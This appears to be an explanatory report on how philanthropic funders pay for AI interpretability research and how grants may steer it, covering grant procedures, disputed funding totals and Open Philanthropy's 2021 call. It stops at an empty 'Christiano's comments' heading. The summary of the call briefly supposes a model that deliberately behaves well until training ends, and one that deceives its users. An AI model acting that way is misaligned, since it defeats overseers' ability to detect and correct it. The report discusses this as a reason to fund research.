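# Philanthropic funding of interpretability research and its effect on the research agenda

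## What interpretability funders pay for and how a grant can steer research

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does, mostly by studying the numbers inside it, which are the weights set during training and the activations computed for each input. The large AI companies employ some of the researchers. Outside those companies, a few philanthropic funders have paid for much of the work, chiefly Open Philanthropy (which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. These funders choose which methods and people to support, so their preferences may have shaped the field, or they may mostly have paid for work that company laboratories and universities had already started. Judging between these explanations requires knowing roughly what the methods are, who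 decides on the money, and what a grant can change.

### What the researchers do

Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure that the network ends up following, and they usually do not know what it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering that procedure as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis.

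One of their examples is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. A person adds the numbers and subtracts twelve. Researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on sums of this kind, and later worked out that it had learned a different method, based on sines and cosines. In simplified form, the network turns each number into an angle, like the position of an hour hand, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y then gives the cosine of the combined angle from products of the stored values, and a matching identity gives the sine. The network scores every possible answer by how well its angle fits the combined one. Because 14 and 2 have the same angle on the clock, the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract twelve.

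A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the cosine of the first number's angle. The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of many neurons' values. A *circuit* is a set of features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the connected parts that multiply the stored values and pick out the answer.

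Large models rarely divide this neatly into parts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, which researchers call *polysemanticity*, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The proposed cause is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to separate them. It splits the first network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will have one meaning.

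To build a *probe*, the researcher instead starts with a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, then collects examples and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to test whether they carry that information. Probes are cheap, but as Sharkey and colleagues caution, they detect correlations, so a probe may pick up information that the model never uses.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand, and also the name of the research community that formed around that aim. Older approaches to interpretability include building models that are interpretable from the start, such as decision trees, and developing attribution methods, which are meant to explain a model's individual decisions. A funder who advertises money for "interpretability" could end up paying for any of these, depending largely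 on how the advertisement defines the word.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes the organisation as the foundation's "outsourced staff" for most of its history. In practice, programme staff find and investigate grants for one couple, and Tuna chairs the organisation. The new name marks a move towards many donors, which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced after directing more than $4 billion across all causes. Some of the new donors may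 owe their fortunes to AI. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports chief executive Alexander Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from small and large donors who care about the long-run future. It belongs to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. A small panel of fund managers decides which grants to make, and most of them are small.

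The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly directs money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* puts the total at about $150 million for more than 300 projects. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira, who evaluates applications for the 2026 round, calls Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. So one of the main sources of money for research outside the AI companies depends at least partly on the value of Anthropic, which does the same research itself.

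Schmidt Sciences is funded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Its staff choose research areas and publish calls for proposals. Apollo Research, a London safety organisation, wrote the 2025 review of open problems for Schmidt Sciences, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and non-profits. A funder that uses such a review to set its priorities is guided partly by company researchers.

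Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. Its staff find and recommend grants, and the donor usually decides whether to fund them. Longview also runs pooled funds, which its staff allocate.

Manifund is a website where applicants post projects publicly and anyone can help fund them. It also runs a programme in which donors give budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who award grants as they see fit.

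### Ways of awarding the money

A request for proposals publicly states the topics and conditions that a funder will pay for. The funder's preferences influence both how staff write the request and which proposals they select, and anyone can later compare the text with the results. Invited grants leave less public evidence, because staff approach a person or organisation they already rate highly and outsiders cannot see who else they considered. Open Philanthropy has used both methods.

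The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) differs in that its panel mostly responds to whoever applies. Its *May 2021* (2021) grant report covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million in total, decided by three regular managers and three guests. The managers score applications and step aside when they are too close to the applicant. Evan Hubinger, for example, was already working with Adam Shimi and did not vote on his one-year stipend. The largest sums went to doctoral study and a new academic lab, but four of the six managers gave the highest possible score to a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Panels of this kind can fund people without university jobs, but their judges come from the same small field as the applicants.

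A regrantor can make a grant without anyone else's agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a close equivalent in its Speculation Grants, through which about 40 "Speculators" can approve awards quickly from personal budgets. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains the incentive with an invented Speculator, Alice, who has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. A later panel judges that grant to be worth the same as 33,000 of the round's most valuable dollars. Tallinn has chosen to return three times that value, so Alice gets $99,000 back and her budget becomes $249,000. She can still back projects that the panel will dislike, but her budget then shrinks, which gives Speculators a reason to anticipate the panel's preferences. Speculators also largely determine which applications the panel evaluates. By SFF's count, over 95 per cent of those evaluated in past rounds had received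 a Speculation Grant.

### The S-process, step by step

SFF makes its main awards through the S-process, where "S" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*). SFF and the funder first draw up a list of candidate evaluators, called recommenders, and SFF invites them.

Each recommender then reads applications and draws a marginal utility function for each one, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant already has. The curve falls as funding increases, usually reaching zero at the point where more money would be useless. The recommenders meet several times, argue mainly about where their curves differ, and revise them. Meanwhile, the funder draws curves for the recommenders, showing how much he wants to defer to each, and these determine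 how much money each one directs.

In the 2021 round, the software simulated the recommenders taking turns, each allocating $1,000 at a time wherever their own curve showed the most remaining value, until the money ran out. The funder can then adjust the result and has the final say.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are evaluating three applicants, who propose work on circuits, probes and a shared software tool. Each applicant could use up to $100,000, with the value of each additional dollar falling linearly to zero at that amount. Ana likes the circuits project, Ben likes the probes project, and both think fairly well of the tool.

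| Applicant | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Award if each directs $40,000 | Award if Ana directs $60,000 and Ben $20,000 | Award if one evaluator uses their average and directs $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits group | 10 | 0 | $40,000 | $48,000 | about $22,000 |
| Probes group | 0 | 10 | $40,000 | $20,000 | about $22,000 |
| Software tool | 6 | 6 | $0 | $12,000 | about $35,000 |

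With equal budgets, Ana's stand-in gives everything to the circuits group, because she values even the fortieth thousand dollars there at 6.1 and never values the tool above 6. Ben's stand-in gives everything to probes. The tool gets nothing, although it has the highest average rating of the three. If the funder trusts Ana more and gives her a larger budget, her stand-in funds the circuits group until she values more money there less than money for the tool, and the tool gets $12,000. An evaluator who averaged Ana's and Ben's ratings would have given the tool the largest award.

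The procedure therefore favours an applicant with one enthusiast over one whom everybody mildly likes, which helps unusual research get funded. To counter this, SFF added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" in 2025 that applies the average of everyone's curves. It directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in that round, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

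The same announcement gives an idea of how much depends on who the recommenders are. SFF had expected its Freedom Track, which concerns concentrations of power, and its Fairness Track to direct $2–4 million each. The three Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the three Fairness recommenders $1.8 million. Groups that do or teach interpretability were funded through different routes. All of the $289,000 for MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, came from the Main Track's recommenders, while $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research non-profit FAR AI came from the synthetic average. Both awards were for general support, as almost all of SFF's were, so the recipients could choose their own methods.

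### Four routes to an agenda effect

An *agenda effect* is a change that funding causes in which methods researchers pursue or in who pursues them. More research of the same kind by the same people does not count. For example, the LTFF once paid for a doctoral student's home-office equipment and a cleaner. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, estimated that $20,000 a year might buy 2 to 8 extra working hours a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. That may be good value, but it does not change the research topic.

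Grants can redirect established researchers. A professor who sees a call for proposals on a problem close to their own might move some students onto it. This change can happen quickly, and it can reverse just as quickly when the grant ends.

A grant can steer research by paying for newcomers' stipends, doctoral places and mentoring. Young researchers have less to give up when choosing a method, and they tend to stay with their choice. Gleave called research direction "sticky" when he considered a $250,000 grant for Amon Elders's doctorate, and worried that Elders might settle on a topic the fund did not value.

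Grants can start organisations or support them through their first years. Once a group has hired people to work on a method and built a reputation on it, the method has institutional support, and the founders' judgement replaces the funder's in most day-to-day decisions.

A grant can also pay for shared tools such as software, trained models, courses and computing time. When a grant makes one kind of experiment possible in an afternoon and its rival still takes a month, people who never applied for money may drift towards the quicker one. Ordinary hardware has some of this effect too. Gleave wrote in a report on an LTFF grant to David Krueger's new lab at Cambridge that the wider group had about two GPUs per student, which limited the experiments anyone there could try.

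### The counterfactual problem

Judging a grant's effect through any of the four routes means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. A paper that follows a grant might have been written anyway. This problem is worse than usual here because funders pick promising people, and the surest sign of promise is that someone is already doing the work.

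Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that most of the doctoral students the fund would like to support can get money elsewhere, so its applications come disproportionately from people whom other funders turned down. Where the fund did pay for a doctorate, he expected that the grant had most often "merely accelerated their entry into a PhD program". Elders seemed to be an exception, since he was ineligible for most other sources. Yet he had five offers of a place, and part of the case for the grant was that waiting for other funding would have delayed him by a year. The grant may therefore have only let him start a year earlier, or it may have added a researcher to the field if he would otherwise have given up. In either case, he chose his own method.

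One funder's money can also replace another's. The LTFF awarded Krueger up to $200,000 and agreed with SFF that the first $120,000 of any SFF award to him would go back to the LTFF. The LTFF's managers thought SFF would probably want to fund him anyway. If either fund had refused, the lab might have received much of the money from the other. SFF's matching pledges make it even harder to tell which funder was responsible for a group's funding. In 2025, SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms in networks during training, but $206,000 of that depended on other donors giving too.

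The funders also don't judge independently. Habryka managed grants at the LTFF, helped design the S-process and serves as a Speculator. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a community with close ties to its major donors and repeat the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Donors and researchers who read the same essays and know the same people can arrive at the same method without either group leading the other. Hurried evaluation probably adds to this. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), a repeat SFF recommender, says he had no time to investigate every exciting application seriously and had to rely heavily on heuristics. Reputation is the obvious heuristic, and it favors people who are already becoming established.

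The same recommender struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but by 2025 had more of them than the fund could support. This suggests that a funder's influence depends on how much money is available relative to the number of good applicants. When money is plentiful, nearly every competent applicant gets some, so the mix of grants largely reflects who applied. A funder is more likely to shape the research agenda when it has to choose among good applicants.

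Judging whether a grant changed a recipient's research requires comparing that research with what the recipient worked on before the award and with what similar researchers did without one. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would make the best comparison, but the LTFF's 2021 report and SFF's 2025 announcement name only successful applicants.

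## How much money there is and why the counts disagree

Public records can support a total of a few million dollars or tens of millions for philanthropic funding of interpretability, because funders rarely treat it as a separate category and people define it differently. The difference matters because a few million dollars over a decade is unlikely to have redirected a field that now publishes hundreds of papers a year, while tens of millions might have.

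### The July 2026 dataset

One attempt at a full count is a dataset, published in July 2026, of 323 events in the history of AI safety since 2005. Its author found 79 grants worth $763.6 million and assigned most of the money to research directions. Field-building, which includes fellowships and training programmes, was the largest category at $326.1 million, while interpretability accounted for $1.04 million.

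The author also searched the preprint server arXiv for papers on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing, and found 69 from 2021 and 657 from 2025. After comparing the papers with the money, the author claimed that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as one would expect from its funding.

The score compares a direction's number of papers with the number expected from its funding, based on the average number of papers per grant dollar across the whole field. If that average were ten papers per million dollars, a direction with $1 million in grants would be expected to have ten papers, and one with 370 would score 37. The score is therefore very sensitive to the funding figure. If the author missed half of the interpretability grants, the true score is half as large.

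The dataset almost certainly omits more than half of all AI safety grants. It has 79 grants from all funders over two decades, while *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the main funders, counts 226 that Coefficient Giving alone published for 2025. The dataset records the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million only as six annual totals, so the fund's money for a group like Timaeus cannot be counted as interpretability funding. Open Philanthropy's individual grants add up to $176.8 million, but its annual totals add up to $304.5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's individual grants add up to $6.4 million, more than the $3.6 million in its annual totals, so the annual series must have gaps.

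The paper counts have problems too, most of which the author acknowledges. The search terms became broader during the project. The author dropped the bare word "interpretability" because it caught papers from all over machine learning. Some of the increase since 2021 may also come from researchers adopting newly popular terms for work they would have done anyway. The growth is also similar to that of AI safety research as a whole. Interpretability papers increased about 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, while the author's separate count of all AI safety papers rose almost 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813.

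### Adding up the grants

Checking the $1.04 million means going through grants one at a time. Open Philanthropy listed its awards under broad focus areas such as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", with no category for interpretability, so anyone adding them up has to rely on titles and descriptions. Some grants can be identified by title alone. Examples from Open Philanthropy are *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* and *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*, which renewed earlier support for the same laboratory. Examples from Good Ventures are *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* and *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*. Other grants can be identified only by their descriptions. The table lists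 twelve awards that present interpretability as a main purpose.

| Recipient | Amount | Record published by |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, for Nora Belrose's research | $2,642,273 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University, David Bau's lab (2024) | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard University, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University, Christopher Potts | $743,500 | Good Ventures |
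| Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 | Good Ventures |
| Northeastern University, David Bau's lab (2022) | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University, postdoctoral post for Sam Marks | $116,072 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI, a more interpretable type of network | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Neel Nanda, independent research | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |
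| FAR AI, interpretability research | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Sincxpress Education, online course | $30,000 | Good Ventures |
| **Total** | **$7,375,990** | |

A count based on the funder's own records can easily be too low. Leaving out the two grants for Bau's lab, the Stanford gift, FAR AI's second project and the course would reduce the total from $7.4 million to $4.85 million. The higher figure is still a minimum, because Open Philanthropy did not publish every grant and other funders also paid for interpretability. For example, Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* describes a further $110,000 from the Longtermism Fund for Wattenberg and Viégas.

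Replacing $1.04 million with $7.4 million, while keeping the field's average unchanged, lowers interpretability's score from 37 to about 5. Attention is still high relative to funding, but most of the original gap arose because the dataset omitted some grants.

### What the label does to the total

The twelve grants are easier to count than the $16,604,737 Open Philanthropy awarded in April 2022 to projects that had answered its 2021 call for alignment research on deep learning. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability, but gives no individual amounts. If all 24 received equal shares, the six interpretability recipients would have received about $4.2 million in total. If they averaged half an equal share, the total would be $2.1 million, and if they averaged twice an equal share, $8.3 million.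 A count based on searching grant titles for the word "interpretability" would include none of this money.

Whether to count some other grants depends on the definition of interpretability. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records $1,557,000 for a group whose work draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics. Many people would call that work interpretability, but the grant description does not use the word. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* records $499,597 for Emma Pierson. Pierson's earlier paper used sparse autoencoders, a method from interpretability, but its purpose was to find patterns in text such as restaurant reviews.

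Redwood Research is the best-funded borderline case, with roughly $25 million from Open Philanthropy according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It is borderline because it worked on interpretability before turning to other methods.

| What counts as interpretability | Open Philanthropy total | Score on the dataset's formula |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's figure | $1.0 million | 37 |
| The twelve grants above | $7.4 million | about 5 |
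| Plus an equal share of the 2021 call | $11.5 million | about 3 |
| Plus Timaeus and the Berkeley study | $13.6 million | just under 3 |
| Plus everything given to Redwood | about $39 million | about 1 |

On the last line, interpretability gets attention in proportion to its funding. The definition used there is too broad, since Redwood spent much of its money on other things. Still, changing the definition moves the score from 37 to 1 for the same papers and grants.

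Mentoring makes the boundary even harder to draw. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* records $660,000 for a programme that covers alignment, interpretability and governance, and does not split the money between them. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists $23,648,000 over two years from May 2025, but the site marks the entry as having failed its own source check, so the amount may be wrong. If it is right, this one grant is more than three times the size of the twelve grants combined, and nobody outside MATS could say how much of it went to training interpretability researchers.

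All of these totals look small relative to the amount of research. The dataset's searches found about 1,220 interpretability papers from 2020 to 2025. The twelve grants come to about $6,000 per paper, enough to support a doctoral student for a month or two at most. Even the $39 million total comes to only about $32,000 per paper. Universities, companies and governments must therefore have paid for most of the work. Philanthropy could still have influenced which methods researchers chose, for instance by supporting a few people whose work others copied.

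### How much comes from one funder

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest funder's share of the money. The available figures for that share cover AI safety as a whole, because nobody has sorted the other funders' grants well enough to calculate it for interpretability alone.

Estimates of the largest funder's share vary widely. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, accounts for 23 per cent of the grants in the July 2026 dataset, or 43 per cent after removing government and company money. For 2025 alone, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million for Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit. On those estimates, Coefficient Giving's share is almost three-quarters. Its own *We’re Urgently Scaling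 Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower 2025 figure, $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, which reduces the share only to about 70 per cent.

The recent figures are probably a better guide to the present than the dataset, which covers many years, contains only some of Open Philanthropy's grants, and includes government budgets that agencies will spend over several years. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* suggests 30 to 40 per cent, but this estimate is hard to trust. It is based on $336 million for AI safety since 2017, and the same article later gives $336 million as the funder's spending on all causes since 2011. Coefficient Giving itself puts that total at more than $4 billion.

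Shortly before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy acknowledged the concentration in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The piece describes the organisation and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and invites other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. It also admits that staff had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and that by 2025 they were trying to catch up. When one organisation provides most of the money, such a delay can leave everyone who depends on it short of funding. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had supported some technical safety research in the meantime.

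The post also appealed to donors. Staff claimed they could typically offer outside funders opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. One reason is that many grantees don't want a single source to provide most of their budget, so an extra dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about another dollar. Total funding can then grow while the largest funder's share stays near half.

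The share also understates the organisation's influence. Its staff were already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in 2025. If those donors follow the advice, they increase the number of funders without adding a separate judgement about which research deserves support.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large funder of the field for a few months in 2022. The July 2026 dataset traces $18.7 million to named AI safety grants between February and August 2022, including $6.6 million for Redwood. After FTX collapsed that November, new grants stopped and some recipients had to return money.

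The dataset compares the $18.7 million with the roughly $160 million that the fund had announced, and treats the difference as money that never arrived. This probably exaggerates the shortfall, because the fund also supported causes besides AI safety, and a broader estimate of its AI safety giving is about $32 million. The loss was still serious. Applicants whom Open Philanthropy had turned down lost one of the few other places to ask for a large grant, and groups that had planned around two major donors now had to compete for funding from one.

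### Governments, investors and AI companies

Governments account for $339 million in the dataset, or 44 per cent of the total, most of it since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest entry at about $159 million. Many of these entries are announced budgets, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Public and private money also overlap. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million listed for a US National Science Foundation programme.

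The author assigned most government money to field-building, evaluations and robustness, so governments seem to have paid for very little interpretability. But the dataset includes only programmes aimed at AI safety. It omits the ordinary public research stipend of a doctoral student who studies sparse autoencoders, and the salary of that student's supervisor. Academic interpretability probably relies heavily on such money, which no count of AI safety funding includes.

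Investors have provided far more money than the twelve grants did. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research and tools, announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That round is about 20 times the total in the first table, and the July 2026 dataset includes only an earlier $50 million round. One of the new investors was Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy also funds academic interpretability. Investors expect a return, so Goodfire has a reason to choose methods that customers will buy, which a grant-funded lab does not have to do.

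The biggest unknown is what AI companies spend on their own interpretability researchers, because they do not usually publish those budgets. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years, but it never gave a dollar amount and disbanded the team less than a year later. For illustration, a team of twenty, which would not be unusually large, would cost $10 million a year at $500,000 per researcher for salary and computing. That is more than the twelve grants from Open Philanthropy, the main philanthropic funder, provided over several years.

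### New money in 2026

Philanthropic budgets are growing so fast that the older totals may soon matter less. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. A recent $160 million award for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is more than 20 times the total of the twelve interpretability grants.

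Even so, the largest funder's share may fall. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that in 2026 Longview will give $350 million, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million and Macroscopic Ventures $100 million. If those estimates and the $1 billion estimate for Coefficient Giving are all correct, Coefficient Giving's share will be about 56 per cent. The estimates are rough. The Longview figure was calculated by doubling the growth in its reported giving over the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's work on "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as model safety. The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its budget, like Tallinn's, depends partly on the value of an AI company.

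Some new funds get much of their money from donors who already supported the field, although different people may choose the grants. Lightcone Commons, for example, plans to award $20 million in 2026 using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, and its first donors include Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Interpretability will receive only part of the increase, and nobody has published a forecast of how much. Individual awards are growing, however. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers between $300,000 and $1 million per project. One award at the top of that range would nearly equal all the interpretability funding since 2005 recorded in the July 2026 dataset.

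Donations from AI company founders and staff could eventually exceed all of this. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders announced that they would donate 80 per cent of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the pledge could be worth $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes and assuming the company keeps its valuation. The co-founders have not named recipients. Coefficient Giving is helping organisations expand early to prepare for a large increase in donations, but its staff do not know how much will arrive or when.

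Someone will also have to decide where the money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment appeal from Coefficient Giving, argues that limited staff time restricts the organisation's work, particularly its search for people to start new projects. Only a few dozen people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, many of them junior, according to a review that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites. Donors from AI companies who lack their own staff may well ask these same people for advice.

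## Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for interpretability proposals

In 2021, Open Philanthropy described in detail the research it wanted to fund and invited anyone to apply. For most of its interpretability grants, it published only a short description after choosing the recipient. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call for proposals, which led to the $16.6 million in awards of April 2022. Comparing the text of the call with the list of recipients gives some idea of how far a funder can steer a field by describing the work it wants to fund.

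### How staff prepared the call

In August 2021 Bergal and Beckstead posted a draft of the call on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and asked for comments within about a week. Open Philanthropy was open to most changes but unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. When a commenter asked about future calls, one of the two replied that this call was an experiment and that they didn't know whether they would run more.

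Open Philanthropy's draft call offered up to $750,000 over two years, with a deadline of 1 December. By the end of October, Open Philanthropy had raised the maximum to $1 million and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022. Staff later extended the deadline by another week. The four research directions were measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI systems truthful and honest.

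Staff had chosen the mechanistic approach to interpretability before they asked the public for comments on the draft, so Forum readers had little chance to influence that direction. The draft linked to full documents on measuring risks and human feedback but had only one paragraph on interpretability. That paragraph defined the direction as "the mechanistic understanding of neural networks", and the final version repeated it word for word.

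The conditions were fairly demanding for a grant of this size. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* gave applicants two to five pages to describe their planned steps, the result they hoped for, and how that result would help prevent AI systems from seeking power at humanity's expense. Staff promised to examine the last part critically. Recipients had to report their progress every six months. Open Philanthropy did not plan to renew the grants, although it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for more funding. The draft application form encouraged applicants to ask for more computing power than academic grants usually cover.

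Applicants had about eleven weeks between the publication of the full text and the extended deadline. A professor could adapt an existing plan in that time, but probably could not learn an unfamiliar method and produce convincing early results with it.

### Who wrote the interpretability section

Chris Olah wrote the call for proposals. He had led the Circuits project at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. The Circuits articles, published in the online journal Distill, explained parts of an image classifier by working out what individual neurons detected and how the weights between them produced those detectors.

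*Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021) states that Olah wrote its text, and that his name was left off the byline so that he would not feel obliged to answer comments. Readers could easily miss his role, because the index page for the call also credits only Bergal and Beckstead for interpretability. That page, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (Bergal, 2021), lists outside or in-house specialists as co-authors of the other three directions.

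Open Philanthropy, the main philanthropic funder, asked Chris Olah, a company researcher, to describe the research it should fund outside companies. He proposed an approach he already favoured. In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, he also argued for studying small pieces of a network until researchers could write the weights by hand. This evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy adopted a preference for circuits that began in a company laboratory.

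### The case from unknown safety problems

Olah divided safety failures into known and unknown problems. Developers can test for a problem they anticipate and train the model to behave better, but they cannot do this for problems that nobody thought to test for. A model might also behave well throughout training and then fail in an unfamiliar situation or, in the extreme case, deliberately behave well until training ended.

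Software engineers face a similar difficulty and deal with it partly by reading the code. Olah compared a network's parameters to the low-level instructions of a compiled program. If researchers could translate the parameters into algorithms people understand, auditors could look for dangerous behaviour without first guessing which input would trigger it.

His example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers who examined its neurons found some that responded to personal characteristics such as religion, pregnancy, disability and mental health. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Bias tests usually focus on race and gender, so an auditor who relied on them could have missed most of these associations. The example supports a modest version of the argument, that looking inside a model can reveal things testers had overlooked,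 but it doesn't show that researchers could find a plan to deceive them in the same way.

Olah then gave six conditions for proposals. Researchers should map parameters to understandable algorithms and prefer a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole. Their methods should work on standard networks, discover algorithms nobody had anticipated, and offer a plausible route to a full explanation. The required human effort could be large but should not grow exponentially with model size.

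These conditions exclude much of what other researchers called interpretability. Training a probe requires choosing a concept in advance, so probes are poorly suited to finding unanticipated algorithms. Attribution methods can show which part of an image affected a classification, but they usually don't recover the computation that connects the two. An applicant could overlook these exclusions when reading Bergal and Beckstead's broad paragraph on the main page, but not when reading Olah's full text.

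He also listed safety questions of particular interest, including what determines whether a language model produces true statements, whether it deliberately deceives its users, and how it stores factual knowledge. Proposals on these questions had an advantage, though the call was also open to work that advanced the general understanding of networks.

### Understanding one network completely

Olah proposed fully reverse-engineering one modern network as a long-term goal and suggested several ways to judge success. Researchers might have a theory of every neuron and prove it layer by layer, assuming that the theories for the previous layer are correct and showing that the weights then produce the next set of features. They might instead explain every weight. For example, a neuron that detects cars should have positive connections from a wheel detector only at the bottom of the image, because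 that is where cars have wheels. Or they might understand the network well enough to rebuild it with handwritten weights, without consulting the original.

Olah judged that researchers had roughly met all these standards for the curve circuits, a small part of InceptionV1 that detects curved lines. InceptionV1 is the image classifier in the Circuits articles. He estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30 per cent of its neurons, which made it by far the most fully reverse-engineered network. He would accept a new network designed to be easier to interpret, provided it performed as well as ordinary ones and was as easy to train.

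### The three directions

Finding more features and circuits was the most direct way to continue this work, and Olah recommended it to beginners because they could expect to find something. He also thought that many features recur in different models, so understanding one network should make the next one easier to understand. If different networks instead have mostly different features, researchers would have to start again with each new model, and companies release models much faster than anyone can explain them.

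The second direction was to scale the method up. The largest circuit reverse-engineered so far had about 50,000 parameters, whereas GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Olah hoped to reduce the gap by finding regularities. For example, the early layers of an image network often contain many copies of the same detector at different angles, so someone who understands one copy nearly understands them all. This had simplified some circuits by up to fifty times. A fifty-fold simplification of GPT-3 would still leave a problem 70,000 times as large as the 50,000-parameter circuit. Researchers would therefore need several such simplifications, or a way to identify the small part of a model that matters for safety and ignore the rest.

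Olah's remaining direction was to resolve polysemanticity. He described an auditor who finds that a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", which looks like bias. But if the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron to cars and waterfalls, the auditor can't tell what their connection means. Olah presented superposition as one possible cause and asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger one in which each neuron had a single meaning. He also asked whether sparser activations would help. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular about two years later, draw on both ideas.

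The call also included several smaller topics, such as comparing two versions of a model so that auditors only need to check the differences. Bergal and Beckstead expected most of the research to be "in a similar vein to Circuits", but they were open to other ideas.

### Christiano's comments

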